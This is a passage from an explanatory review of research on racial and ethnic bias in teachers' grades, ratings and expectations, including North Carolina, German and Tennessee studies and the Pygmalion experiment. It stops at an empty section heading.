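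They put more weight on a simpler comparison, in which they expressed test scores and grades in standard deviations and subtracted the minority students' gap in grades from their gap in test scores. Minority students were 0.62 behind on the German test but only 0.36 behind in teachers' German grades, so the gap was 0.26 smaller in grades. In math, it was 0.20 smaller. About half of this difference arose because minority students were more often in classes with lenient grading.

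This comparison avoids the problem of test error, but it assumes that a gap in skill should be equally large in grades, which may not be true because grades also reflect other things. If skill accounts for half of the variation in grades, and the two groups are equal in everything else that affects grades, a gap of 0.62 in skill becomes 0.62 × √0.5, or about 0.44, in grades. The gap would shrink by 0.18 without any favouritism. The corrected estimate of 0.10, which compares students in the same class, is probably a better guide.

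Teachers who said they demanded less from low-ability students also showed a bigger difference in German, 0.32 compared with 0.18 for other teachers. In math, the two groups did not differ significantly. A generous grade, like warm praise, can therefore accompany a low expectation. Students from poorly educated families without an immigrant background also did better in grades than on tests, so teachers may be making allowances for disadvantage in general.

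Rangel and Shi report a contrasting result from an experiment in Germany, in which Sprietsma (2013) gave teachers identical exam answers with randomly assigned names and found bias against those with Turkish-sounding names. Both results could be right, since a teacher might mark down a stranger's work because of the name but be lenient with a student whose difficulties they know.

### Where the results disagree

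The table gives each group's ratings relative to White students, or in Germany to students without an immigrant background. "Points" are percentage points.

| Study | Group | Gap at equal scores | After correcting for test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgess and Greaves, England | Black Caribbean and Black African | Lower | No correction |
| Botelho and colleagues, Brazil | Black | Lower | Still lower, by about half as much |
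| Rangel and Shi, North Carolina, new teachers | Black | 0.07 standard deviations lower | No correction |
| Shi and Zhu, North Carolina | Asian | 4.3 points more likely to be over-rated | About 6 points more likely |
| Zhu, North Carolina | Black | Less likely to be proficient: 0.4 points in math, 2.0 in reading | More likely: 1.8 to 2.7 points in math, 0.6 to 3.2 in reading |
| Bredtmann and colleagues, Germany | Students from immigrant families | 0.03 (German) and 0.05 (math) standard deviations higher | 0.10 higher in German |

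The results from Brazil and North Carolina conflict most clearly. Both studies corrected for test error, and Zhu's corrections included the one used in Brazil, yet their estimates still have opposite signs. Zhu suggests that institutional differences may explain this. For example, American teachers may be under more pressure to appear fair, or the American tests may be less fair to Black students.

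The conflict within North Carolina is easier to resolve. Zhu's uncorrected estimates agree with Rangel and Shi's that teachers rated Black students lower, and only after the correction does Zhu find that teachers rated them higher. Rangel and Shi's gap is larger than Zhu's uncorrected one, and the difference may partly reflect poverty, which Zhu adjusted for and Rangel and Shi's main analysis did not. Before correction, Zhu found that teachers were 3.8 percentage points less likely to rate poor students proficient in math than classmates of the same race with equal scores, and the gap was still about 2 points after correction.

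The results also vary by subject. Rangel and Shi found a larger racial gap in reading (0.079 points) than in math (0.039). We would not expect this from test error alone, because the reading tests were more reliable. Judging reading may leave more room for opinion than judging math. Bredtmann and colleagues cite a study in England by Burn, Fumagalli and Rabe (2024), which compared grades based on teachers' predictions with grades from blind-marked exams and found that teachers' grades put ethnic minority students at a disadvantage in English but an advantage in math.

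### When the same work gets a different rating

Even if teachers don't underrate Black students on average, some may do so because of their earlier experiences. Rangel and Shi measured how far White students outscored Black students in each teacher's first class, using tests taken before the teacher met them. In later classes, teachers whose first class had higher-scoring White students rated Black students 0.068 points below White classmates with equal scores. For other teachers, the gap was 0.021 points.

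Test error could explain part of this. The false gap is larger in classes where the groups' true skills are further apart, and a teacher who stays at one school may have many such classes. But when Rangel and Shi compared teachers who had started at the same school, the first class still had an effect, though it was about 40 percent smaller. The racial gap in a class the teacher had not yet taught had no detectable effect.

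The effect was also specific to gender. A wide racial gap among the boys in a teacher's first class predicted lower ratings for Black boys in later years, but not for Black girls. A gap among the girls predicted lower ratings for Black girls and had no clear effect on boys. Test error seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

Teachers later rated Black students lower if the weakest Black student in their first class had scored below more of the White students. How the strongest Black student compared with White classmates made no clear difference. This is consistent with teachers noticing evidence for a stereotype more readily than evidence against it, although Rangel and Shi could not rule out ordinary learning from experience. Their data on second-year classes were too imprecise to show whether the first class matters more than the second.

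Teachers' ratings of a student can also depend on the student's classmates. Shi and Zhu compared classes taught by the same teacher in the same course, with either one Asian student or none. With an Asian student present, teachers were 0.5 percentage points less likely to over-rate Black students relative to White classmates, and 0.6 percentage points less likely to over-rate Hispanic students. This widened the usual gaps by about a quarter. The effect came from classes with high-achieving Asian students. High-achieving Black or Hispanic students had no similar effect.

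These effects are small, but they matter for interpreting Zhu's average. A teacher who rates a Black student lower because of students in an earlier class, or because of an Asian classmate, is responding to something other than the student's mastery of the subject. An average gap can be close to zero even when some teachers are too harsh and others are too generous.

### Ratings may cover more than the test

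Teachers' ratings can properly reflect skills and behaviour that a test doesn't measure. If racial groups differ in those skills or behaviour, a fair teacher's ratings will differ by race among pupils with the same test score.

North Carolina's ratings are less open to this objection than ordinary grades. The state told teachers to judge only mastery of the tested subject, and warned them that grades often reflect other things, such as missing homework. Teachers also had a written description of each level, which may also have limited bias, given what Quinn reported in Education Next about rubrics. German grades, by contrast, give roughly equal weight to written exams and oral participation. Bredtmann and colleagues cite research in which students from immigrant families took part in math classes less often, if anything, so participation probably doesn't explain their higher grades.

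Teachers may not have followed North Carolina's instructions, so researchers also adjusted for behaviour. Rangel and Shi found that, in the years with suspension records, adding suspensions to the regression reduced the racial gap only from 0.071 to 0.065 points. Adding time spent on homework and free reading had a similarly small effect. Zhu adjusted for earlier attendance and discipline, and the corrected gap still favoured Black students.

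If schools discipline Black students more harshly for the same behaviour, suspension records contain racial bias, and adjusting for them can hide bias in the ratings. Zhu left discipline out of the main analysis for this reason. Including it barely changed the results, so recorded behaviour probably explains little of the gap in North Carolina. Unrecorded factors, such as how often a student spoke up in class, could still have had an influence.

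### The test itself may be unfair

Blind marking keeps the marker's prejudice from affecting scores, but the questions can still favour one group. For example, a reading passage may assume knowledge that is more common in White families. If a test understates Black students' skill by 0.1 standard deviations and teachers understate it by the same amount, ratings and scores will agree and the teachers will look unbiased. If the teachers rate Black students' skill accurately, they will seem to favour them.

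A second test helps correct for bad luck on one day, which tends not to recur, but it can't correct for an unfair type of question that can appear every year. Zhu's results therefore show that teachers rate Black students slightly above their test scores, but not necessarily above their real skill.

Zhu considered several explanations. If teachers made allowances for hardship, they should also have rated poor students higher, but they rated them lower. If White teachers held Black students to a lower standard, the gap should have been larger among White teachers than among Black teachers, but it wasn't. In that comparison, the corrected math estimates have the opposite sign from Zhu's main results, so the reading estimates are safer to rely on. Zhu concluded that the most likely explanations were unfair tests and teachers' wish to give socially acceptable answers, but could not choose between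 them without more information about the tests.

Researchers have had more success checking whether language makes the tests unfair. If the tests understated Asian students' skill because of language or culture, teachers should have over-rated those who spoke another language at home by more than those who spoke English. Shi and Zhu found the opposite. In Germany, Bredtmann and colleagues studied tests of English as a foreign language, where weak German should matter little, and found that minority students still did better in grades than on the test. The difference was smaller among students who spoke only German at home, so language probably explains some of it.

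This method would also miss one form of bias even if the test were fair and perfectly reliable. Suppose a teacher expects little of a Black student in September and sets easier work all year. By May the student has learned less, and gets both a low score and a low rating. The two agree, so the regression shows no bias, although the teacher's low expectation helped to produce both. Rangel and Shi acknowledge this limit, as do Shi and Zhu, who say they may therefore underestimate racial bias.

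## Comparing Black and White teachers of the same student

Researchers who compare teachers' ratings with test scores need the test to be fair and reliable. They can avoid relying on a test by asking two teachers about the same student. In the United States, non-Black teachers tend to expect less of a Black student than Black teachers of the same student do. Other researchers have found that Black children who have a Black teacher in the early grades are more likely to enrol in college. Black teachers' higher expectations could explain this, but other explanations also fit the evidence.

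### The gap before and after adjusting for grades

Most of the evidence on forecasts comes from the Education Longitudinal Study, a federal survey of students who were in tenth grade in 2002. Each student's math teacher and English teacher answered the question "How far do you think [the student] will go in school?" The seven possible answers ranged from not finishing high school to earning a doctorate or other advanced degree. *Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2018) reports that the two teachers disagreed about slightly more than a fifth of students. The most common disagreement was over whether a student who started college would finish.

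In *Who believes in me?*, Gershenson, Holt and Papageorge (2016) analysed both forecasts for about 8,400 students. They estimated how much less likely teachers were to expect Black students than White students to get a four-year degree, then repeated the estimate comparing increasingly similar students.

| What the compared students have in common | Expectations of Black students relative to White students |
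|---|---|
| Sex | 22 points lower |
| Also family income and mother's education | 13 points lower |
| Also ninth-grade grades, and math and reading scores | 10 points higher |
| Also the school | 3 points higher |

Differences in family background, grades and test scores therefore more than account for the raw gap. Black students' 10-point advantage shrinks to 3 points when students are compared within the same school, because Black students more often attended schools where teachers expected more of students with the same grades and scores. Those 3 points could be due to chance. Gershenson, Holt and Papageorge suggest that teachers might expect more of Black students than of White students with the same record because they think college admissions and financial aid policies will help Black students, or because they think students who did well despite obstacles must be unusually motivated.

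In a smaller sample of 6,060 students, Papageorge and colleagues found that math teachers expected less of Black students than of White students, even after they adjusted for family income and ninth-grade grades, but English teachers did not. These results are less favourable to Black students than the estimates in the table, which combine the two subjects and also adjust for test scores and mother's education.

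Teachers' forecasts could be unfair even if the adjusted gap is small, because teachers also assign the grades used in the adjustment. If ninth-grade teachers marked Black students too harshly, a Black student would be more able than a White student with the same grades, and equal forecasts would underrate the Black student. The adjusted gap is also an average over all teachers, so it could be zero even if Black and White teachers had very different expectations of the same Black students.

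### How the two-teacher comparison works

Gershenson, Holt and Papageorge gave each forecast a value of 1 if the teacher expected a four-year degree and 0 if not. They treated it as a sum of several parts:

forecast = subject + student + b × teacher's background + d × mismatch + error

The student term covers everything about the student that affects both forecasts equally, such as ability, motivation and family money. The teacher's background includes experience and qualifications. Mismatch equals 1 if the teacher and student are different races and 0 if they are the same race, so d is the effect of racial mismatch on the forecast.

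There is one such equation for the math teacher and another for the English teacher. Subtracting one from the other gives:

difference in forecasts = difference between subjects + b × difference in teachers' backgrounds + d × difference in mismatch + difference in errors

The student term cancels out because it is the same in both equations, so the researchers can remove the effect of a student's motivation without measuring it or even knowing that it matters. The mismatch term also cancels out if both teachers are Black or neither is, so for Black students the estimate of d depends on those with one Black teacher and one teacher of another race.

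Suppose that, among Black students with a Black math teacher and a White English teacher, 50 percent of the math teachers and 42 percent of the English teachers expect the student to earn a degree. Among Black students with a White math teacher and a Black English teacher, 38 percent of the math teachers and 48 percent of the English teachers do. The Black teachers are more optimistic by 8 points in the first group and 10 in the second, an average of 9. The two gaps differ because English teachers in this example are 1 point more optimistic than math teachers. It doesn't matter if one group of students is stronger than the other, because each comparison is between two teachers of the same student.

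The method cannot detect bias that both teachers share. If Black and White teachers all underestimated Black students' chances by 10 points, the subtraction would cancel the error and d would be zero. The method also relies on few students. The survey data include 1,840 pairings of a Black student with a teacher, and the teacher was Black in about 19 percent of them, or roughly 350, so at most about 350 Black students can have had one Black teacher and one teacher of another race.

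### Lower forecasts from teachers of another race

Gershenson, Holt and Papageorge found that teachers of another race were 9 percentage points less likely than Black teachers to expect the same Black student to finish a four-year degree, and 12 points more likely to expect the student to go no further than high school. The 9-point estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly 20 points. The 12-point estimate is more certain, with a margin of about 8 points. It is also large, given that teachers expected no more than high school for 31 percent of Black students.

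General optimism among Black teachers doesn't seem to explain the 12-point difference for Black students, because teachers of other races were just as likely as White teachers to expect a White student to stop at high school. It could explain part of the 9-point effect on expecting a Black student to finish a degree. Teachers of other races were 3 points more likely than White teachers to expect a White student to finish one, though that difference is not statistically significant.

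Racial mismatch made math teachers 15 percentage points less likely to expect a Black student to finish college. The estimate for English teachers was 7 points and not statistically significant. The effect was 11 points for Black boys and 7 for Black girls. The differences between subjects and between boys and girls are both uncertain. The 8-point difference between subjects, for example, has a margin of error of about 12 points.

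The teacher's sex may matter as well as race. Black women were about 20 percentage points less likely than White teachers to expect a Black boy to stop at high school, and almost 30 points less likely than Black men were. These figures come from only about 430 Black boys, few of whom had a Black male teacher, so a larger sample might give different results.

### Could schools have given White teachers weaker students?

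The subtraction removes only what is the same about a student in both classes. Suppose a school put Black students who struggled with math in White teachers' math classes, but assigned English classes differently. The White math teachers would see weaker work than the students' English teachers, and might make lower forecasts for that reason alone.

Gershenson, Holt and Papageorge checked for this in two ways. They adjusted for each student's ninth-grade grade in the same subject, and the results barely changed. They also compared White and nonwhite teachers in the same school and subject. For each teacher, they calculated the average ninth-grade grades of White students and of nonwhite students. If schools had given White teachers the weaker nonwhite students, the gap between these averages should have been wider in White teachers' classes.

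Among White teachers' students, nonwhite students were 0.15 grade points behind White students. Among nonwhite teachers' students, the gap was 0.09 points wider, a difference that chance could explain. If the difference was real, it should have made nonwhite teachers less optimistic about their nonwhite students, but the forecasts show the opposite. The researchers found no significant sorting by family income or mother's education either.

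This test can detect sorting only on traits that the survey recorded, and it groups all nonwhite students together. The survey also didn't give teachers ID numbers, so the researchers had to work out which students shared a teacher by matching teachers on race, sex, subject, experience and qualifications, which probably led to some mistakes.

### Disruption, inattention and who is right

Thomas Dee's *A Teacher Like Me* (2005) had earlier used the two-teacher method to study ratings of behaviour. Its data came from a federal survey that began in 1988, in which two teachers described each student. According to Gershenson, Holt and Papageorge's summary, a teacher of a different race or sex from the student was more likely than a matching teacher to see the student as frequently disruptive, frequently inattentive and less likely to complete homework.

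Both teachers could be right about the student's behaviour, because the student may be more disruptive in one class than in the other. The student may dislike one of the teachers, or respond to being treated with suspicion. Dee's result therefore shows that something differs between the two classrooms, but not whether the difference is in the teachers' perceptions or the student's conduct.

Disagreements about whether a student will earn a degree are different, because the student either will or won't. Still, two careful teachers could reasonably make different forecasts based on what happens in their own classes, for example if the student excels in math and struggles in English. But that can't explain why forecasts differ systematically with the teacher's race, unless schools sort students in the way described above or students work differently for teachers of different races.

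The two-teacher comparison also can't show whether White teachers expect too little of Black students, Black teachers expect too much, or both.

Teachers' opinions of a student can differ without any difference in how much the student learns. Ehrenberg, Goldhaber and Brewer (1995), in *Do Teachers' Race, Gender, and Ethnicity Matter?*, used the same survey as Dee and concluded that a teacher's race was much more likely to affect evaluations of students than how much the students learned.

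Mismatch may affect students' later choices, though. In the 2002 survey, Black students were 4 percentage points less likely to take another course in a subject during high school if their tenth-grade teacher in that subject was of another race. The effect was 8 points for Black boys and zero for Black girls. Gershenson, Holt and Papageorge consider this suggestive evidence that biased expectations have lasting effects. But a student might also continue with a subject because of a good relationship with the teacher, whatever the teacher expected.

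### Black teachers and college enrolment in Tennessee

Better evidence on long-run outcomes comes from Project STAR, an experiment on class size that began in Tennessee in the 1980s. Participating schools, many of them in poor areas, randomly assigned children and teachers to small or regular classes from kindergarten to third grade. So chance determined which Black children in a school had a Black teacher.

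Gershenson, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Same-Race Teachers*, followed 4,064 of the Black children into adulthood and compared those who had entered the same school in the same year. Some children changed class type or left after their first year, and they may have differed from those who stayed. The researchers therefore used the instrumental variables method. They used only the random assignment to predict whether each child would have a Black teacher, as if every child had stayed in the assigned type of class, and based their estimates on those predictions.

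The table shows the estimated effects of having at least one Black teacher by the end of third grade. Effects and margins of error are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Share of Black students | Effect of a Black teacher | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a college entrance exam | 25% | +6.1 | ±5.1 |
| Enrolled in any college | 31% | +5.9 | ±5.3 |
| Enrolled in a two-year college | 21% | +6.2 | ±4.9 |
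| Enrolled in a four-year college | 19% | +1.5 | ±4.1 |
| Earned a college degree | 9% | +0.4 | ±3.5 |

The increase in enrolment came almost entirely from two-year colleges, and there was no clear effect on degrees. The margin of error includes an increase of nearly 4 percentage points in the share of students earning a degree, which would be large given that only 9 percent of these students earned one. The college records were also incomplete. They covered institutions with about 80 percent of Tennessee's undergraduates at the time, and some of those institutions did not report degrees.

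Gershenson, Hart and colleagues accept that enrolling in college without finishing may not have paid off for some students, but they cite research finding that even incomplete community college courses raise earnings enough, on average, to cover their cost.

The evidence on high school graduation is weaker. The paper's headline estimate is that having a Black teacher raised Black students' graduation rate by 9 percentage points, but graduation records were missing for 63 percent of the Black students. Among those with records, the estimate was 8.7 points and not statistically significant. The estimate rose to 9.8 points and became significant when the researchers filled in the missing outcomes with a statistical model.

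They also tried two extreme assumptions. Counting everyone without a record as a graduate reduced the effect to 1.1 points, which was not significant. Counting them all as non-graduates gave a significant effect of 7.7 points. The researchers consider the second assumption more realistic because students without records had often left the state's public schools. But Black students who had a Black teacher were also 6.6 points more likely to have a record. About two-thirds of the Black students with records had graduated, so the additional records alone could produce an apparent effect of about 4.4 points. The additional records reflect a real benefit if they exist because more students stayed in school, but not if the reason was clerical.

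An earlier draft of *The long-run impacts of same-race teachers* gave smaller estimates, of 5 points for graduation and 4 for college enrolment. According to the published paper, that draft mainly compared children by the race of their first teacher. The comparison group therefore included children who had a Black teacher in later years, which probably made the effects look smaller.

Black teachers had no significant effect on White students' graduation or college enrolment. The researchers could not measure the effect of White teachers on White students, because nearly all White students had at least one White teacher.

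### Later replications and mixed results

Gershenson, Hart and colleagues repeated the analysis with children who entered third grade in North Carolina between 2001 and 2005. The state did not assign teachers at random, so the researchers used changes in the share of Black teachers from one year's intake to the next at the same school. They assumed these changes, which could result from a retirement or parental leave, were unrelated to the students' prospects.

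The clearest effects were among Black students who were poor in every year from third to eighth grade. When the share of Black teachers was 10 percentage points higher, the dropout rate among boys in this group, which averaged 17.8 percent, was almost 1 point lower. There was no effect on girls' dropout rate. The share of the group, boys and girls together, who said they planned to attend a four-year college was about 0.7 points higher. Among all Black students, the dropout rate was only about 0.2 points lower, and the change in college plans was not significant.

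The North Carolina result supports the Tennessee result but doesn't reproduce it exactly, because the North Carolina data record plans for four-year college, while the increase in Tennessee was in enrolment at two-year colleges. A higher share of Black teachers also predicted more college plans among students who never had a Black classroom teacher in those grades. Black teachers may have mentored students outside their own classes, or the schools may have differed in some other way in the years when they had more Black teachers.

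Gershenson, Hart and colleagues also cite a study by Scott Delhommer that found similar long-run effects in Texas, including for Hispanic students taught by Hispanic teachers.

Studies of more immediate outcomes have had mixed results. *The Impact of Same Race Teachers* (Kurylo, 2022) used data from the Measures of Effective Teaching project, which randomly assigned teachers to classes in several American school districts. Black students did better on math tests with a Black teacher, but the effect in English was small and not significant.

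The Fordham Institute describes another study, in which students randomly assigned to a teacher of colour in fourth or fifth grade were 8 percentage points less likely to be chronically absent in high school. However, these teachers' students, both White and of colour, tended to have higher suspension rates. So if teachers of colour improve students' outcomes, leniency is not always the reason.

### Why a Black teacher might help

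Teachers' expectations may be one reason for the effects in Tennessee, but the analysis did not measure them. The 2002 survey did record teachers' forecasts, but those teachers taught tenth grade in a later decade. Blazar (2024) notes in *Why Black Teachers Matter* that researchers know more about the benefits of same-race teachers for students than about why they occur.

Gershenson, Hart and colleagues could reject the explanation that Black teachers were simply better at their jobs, because White students should then have benefited too. Black teachers in the Tennessee schools had about three more years of experience than their White colleagues, but adjusting for experience and qualifications hardly changed the results.

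Black teachers may instead be better at teaching Black students, for example because they interpret these students' behaviour more accurately or use more familiar examples. They may also be role models. A child who knows few Black graduates may start to see college as a possibility after a year with a Black teacher. Both effects could occur even if Black and White teachers made the same forecasts for a student.

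Part of the effect may come from better attendance and learning. Black children whose first teacher in the experiment was Black missed about one fewer day of school that year and scored slightly higher in math. Adjusting for absences and math scores reduced the estimated effect of having a Black first teacher on college enrolment by 39 percent. This doesn't show that better attendance and scores caused the increase in enrolment, because an inspiring teacher, or one with high expectations, could improve all three separately.

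In North Carolina, the share of teachers who were Black men affected poor Black boys' college plans about three times as much as the share who were Black women, although the difference was only marginally significant. Gershenson, Hart and colleagues see this as a sign that role models matter, since boys may identify more with men. But the same pattern would appear if Black male teachers had higher expectations of Black boys' chances in college than Black female teachers did. The 2002 survey includes too few Black men teaching Black boys to test this.

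## Do expectations change test scores?

A lower expectation does the most harm if it makes the student learn less. Experiments and large studies of ordinary classrooms suggest that teachers' expectations affect test scores, but usually only a little. The effect of one year's expectations also tends to fade. Researchers disagree about whether the effect is much larger for some students, including Black students, and with some teachers.

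### The Pygmalion experiment

In the mid-1960s, Robert Rosenthal, a Harvard psychologist, and Lenore Jacobson, an elementary school principal, told teachers at a school in South San Francisco that the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition" had identified pupils who were about to make unusual intellectual progress. The test was actually an ordinary IQ test, and the researchers had picked these "spurters" at random, about 20 percent of the children in each of 18 classrooms.

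Eight months later the children took an IQ test again. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1966), in *Teachers' Expectancies*, reported that the spurters had gained more than their classmates, mainly in the younger grades. Since chance had decided who was a spurter, a real difference in promise was an unlikely explanation. Their book *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) made the experiment famous, and psychologists still call the influence of a teacher's expectations the Pygmalion effect. It gave these average gains in IQ points:

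| Grade | Number of spurters | Spurters' gain | Other children's gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 12.0 | +15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 7.0 | +9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 2.2 | +3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 8.4 | +3.8 |

The overall difference of 3.8 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation on a typical IQ scale. Most of it came from the first two grades, which together had only 19 spurters. In grades three to six, the spurters gained only about one point more than the other children. The large first-grade difference depends on seven children, and a rough calculation puts its margin of error at about 10 points.

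Simply Psychology's *Pygmalion Effect* lists three explanations Rosenthal and Jacobson offered for why the effect varied with age. Younger children may be easier to influence, they may not yet have a reputation in the school, and their teachers may know less about them and so be more likely to believe a false label.

Rosenthal and Jacobson planted only high expectations, so their experiment can't show whether low ones do harm. They also didn't manipulate race. The school's main minority group was Mexican. Mexican children gained somewhat more than others from being named as spurters, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the Mexican boys, those who looked more Mexican to a panel of teachers seemed to benefit more, but there were only seven of these boys, and the girls showed no such pattern.

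### Doubts about the IQ scores

Robert Thorndike, an expert on educational testing, attacked the book in a 1968 review because the IQ scores at the start of the experiment were implausible. According to the blog Learning and the Brain, one first-grade class scored so low that psychologists of the time would have classified its children as "mentally deficient". The blog suggests that the children appeared to gain because a later test result was more accurate.

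Bad scores at the start would inflate the gains of spurters and other children alike, so they could explain the difference between the groups only if they affected one more than the other. With seven spurters in first grade, that could easily have happened by chance. The scores on the reasoning part of the test are especially doubtful. Children in the first two grades who were not spurters gained an average of 27 points on it in a year, and girls who were spurters gained 40 points more than the other girls.

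The psychologist Lee Jussim reviews the dispute in *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, a chapter that relies partly on later critiques by Richard Snow. Jussim writes that the whole effect depended on extreme scores, some of them outside the test's valid range. But he also points out that the two sides never disagreed by much, since the critics thought the effect on IQ was zero and the supporters' own figures showed a small one.

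Rosenthal soon repeated the experiment with Judith Evans in two schools in a small Midwestern town, where the families were middle-class and the average IQ at the start was 105, compared with 98 in the first experiment. Children named as spurters gained no more in total IQ than the others. On the reasoning test, the results for boys and girls were the opposite of those in California. Boys named as spurters gained over 16 points and other boys less than 9, while girls named as spurters gained just over 5 and other girls about 15. Both patterns were reported as highly statistically significant. Unreliable reasoning scores seem a simpler explanation for the reversal, though the schools may really have differed in this way.

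Many other researchers tried similar experiments. Only slightly more than a third of the replications found a statistically significant effect, according to a review by Lee Jussim and Kent Harber (2005), *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, quoted in Hill and Jones (2021), *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*. That is a low share for a supposedly powerful effect, but far more than the one in twenty that chance would produce if there were no effect. If many failed experiments went unpublished, though, the true share could be much closer to one in twenty.

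In 1984, Stephen Raudenbush combined the experiments and found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations. The effect was larger when teachers had barely met their pupils before receiving the false information, which helped explain the mixed results. A teacher who has watched a child read for two months has good reason to ignore a test that predicts a sudden spurt.

This finding matters for racial bias because a teacher can usually form an impression of a student's race on the first day, before seeing any work. If teachers' early expectations are more biased than their later ones, bias could do the most damage in the first weeks of the year. The Pygmalion experiments can't test this, because the researchers supplied the expectations.

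### From planted expectations to real ones

Few researchers would falsely tell teachers that a child has little potential, so they mostly have to study low expectations that teachers form themselves. They then have to separate the effect of the expectation on the child from the teacher's ability to predict how the child will do.

One approach is to estimate what a teacher should expect of a child from the child's measured skills, and treat any difference from the teacher's actual expectation as an error. Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, did this with 1,026 first-graders in 64 German classrooms. Children whose teachers expected too much of them tended to do better by the end of the year than children who started with similar skills. However, an apparent error may be real knowledge about the child that the tests missed.

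The German researchers also examined teachers' feedback in 19 of the classrooms, with 354 students. Rosenthal had earlier proposed that teachers treat favoured students more warmly, give them more informative feedback, teach them more or harder material, and give them more chances to succeed. According to Hill and Jones, children in the German classrooms whose teachers expected too much of them got more feedback about their performance, but feedback did not explain much of the link between expectations and learning. A 1985 review by Harris and Rosenthal had found the strongest links for warmth and for the material taught, so expectations may affect learning more through these than through feedback.

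### Optimistic teachers in North Carolina

Hill and Jones used the same four-level North Carolina ratings that Rangel and Shi, and also Zhu, examined for racial bias. Teachers were rating students' present skill, but Hill and Jones treat the ratings as a sign of what the teacher had expected during the year. The data cover about 2.5 million ratings by nearly 17,000 teachers.

In a simple comparison by Hill and Jones, students whose teachers rated them one level higher scored 0.84 standard deviations higher on the test. The gap was 0.28 among students with the same score the year before, and it fell to 0.08 when Hill and Jones compared each student only with the same student in other years. Over nine-tenths of the original gap therefore came from differences between students that teachers had correctly noticed.

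Even the last comparison could mislead, because a student's circumstances change. A student who misses two months through illness will probably get both a lower rating and a lower score. Hill and Jones therefore used each teacher's ratings from other years to estimate how optimistic the teacher generally was, adjusting for the students' earlier scores, their classmates and the teacher's record of raising scores. They then compared the same student's results under more and less optimistic teachers. The student's illness can't affect how the teacher rated other children in other years.

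Hill and Jones estimate that a rating one full level higher raises a student's test score by 0.067 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.012. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Replacing a typical teacher with a more optimistic one would do far less, because even optimistic teachers rate most students as their colleagues would. A teacher one standard deviation more optimistic than average gave ratings about 0.1 of a level higher, and the estimates imply that the teacher's students scored about 0.007 standard deviations higher. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of a full level.

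Hill and Jones tested their method on next year's teacher, who can't affect this year's score, so the true effect had to be zero. Yet an ordinary regression, with many adjustments, showed that students scored 0.070 standard deviations higher this year if next year's teacher would rate them one level higher. The same type of regression gave 0.074 for the current teacher, so its estimates clearly reflected something about the students. With the optimism method, the figure for next year's teacher fell to 0.008.

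The method still can't separate the effect of a teacher's optimism from the effects of other things optimistic teachers do. They may also be more encouraging or set harder work, and some of that may have nothing to do with their expectations. Optimistic teachers did not differ noticeably from others in experience, qualifications, race or sex, so there is no obvious alternative explanation, but these characteristics describe a teacher only crudely.

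The benefit had disappeared a year later, unless the student kept the same teacher. For students who did, a rating one level higher at the end of the first year raised the second year's score by about 0.18. This may be a better estimate of the effect of an early expectation, because the teacher formed it before teaching the second year's material. However, few students had the same teacher twice, and the margin of error is about 0.19.

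The total harm that low expectations could do depends greatly on whether their effects fade. A student whose teachers all rated them one level too low for 12 years would end up 0.8 standard deviations behind if each year's effect of 0.067 standard deviations lasted, but never more than 0.067 behind if each effect disappeared within a year. Even then, a low score in one important year could keep the student out of an advanced course, and a teacher's low forecast could influence whether the student finishes college even if it doesn't change their test scores.

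### When students notice what the teacher believes

A recent Stanford study found longer-lasting effects. It measured "reflected potential", or how much students think a teacher believes in their potential. A student who is doing well might report a more supportive teacher for that reason alone, so the researchers used classmates' reports instead of the student's own. Among 16,176 students, higher reflected potential predicted larger gains in math for up to three years. The researchers describe the effect as similar in size to those of well-known influences such as family background and the quality of instruction.

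In a second part of the study, schools had randomly assigned teachers to 188 class sections. Random assignment rules out that teachers who believed in their students simply had better classes, but it doesn't separate belief from the teacher's other qualities. For example, students may feel that a teacher who explains fractions well also believes in them. Students' attitudes explained part of the link with test scores, because students with higher reflected potential were less likely to dismiss schoolwork as unimportant.

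Students of colour felt less strongly that their teachers saw potential in them ("reflected potential"). If reflected potential raises scores, this difference would widen racial gaps in achievement. The difference doesn't show that teachers privately thought less of these students, because teachers may have communicated the same belief less clearly, or students may have had reasons from earlier years to doubt it.

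In *Great Expectations?*, Asim, Jain and Khandelwal randomly chose some students to receive a high expectation for their performance from their teacher. These students' math scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations compared with students who received no message. But telling students only how they had done in the past raised scores by 0.18, so most of the benefit may have come from getting a personal message. Better evidence for an effect of the expectation itself is that students who by chance received more ambitious expectations improved more. The messages were explicit, though, and in most classrooms students have to guess what the teacher expects.

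### The case that teachers are mostly right

Jussim and Harber argued in 2005 that self-fulfilling prophecies in classrooms are real but typically small, and more likely to fade than to build up. In their view, teachers' expectations may predict outcomes mainly because the expectations are accurate. The fall from 0.84 to 0.08 in North Carolina fits this argument well.

*Investigating how the accuracy of teacher expectations of pupil performance* compared teachers' expectations in England with pupils' scores on national tests in English, math and science. The expectations accounted for 78 percent of the variation in scores at age 11 and 85 percent at age 14. These figures don't rule out teacher influence, because expectations would also match scores if they had caused them. But for influence to explain most of the match, teachers' expectations would have to outweigh nearly everything else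 that makes one child score higher than another, and no experiment has found an effect nearly that large.

Jussim's later review of evidence from ordinary classrooms, *Teacher Expectations* (2019), put the effects at between 0 and 0.4, with most between 0.1 and 0.2. The simple average was 0.17, but it fell to 0.07 when larger studies were given more weight. Jussim found a correlation of −0.71 between study size and effect size, and attributes it to selective publication. Only a large effect can reach statistical significance in a small study, and journals rarely publish results near zero, so the small studies that are published tend to overestimate the effect.

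Teachers' expectations can be highly accurate on average and still be biased against one group. If teachers underestimated every Black student's score by 0.1 standard deviations, their expectations would still explain almost as much of the variation in scores as they would without that bias, because differences between individual students are much larger. Jussim's argument limits how much teachers' errors can matter for the typical student, but it is much less informative about how those errors are distributed by race.

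### Are stigmatised students more affected?

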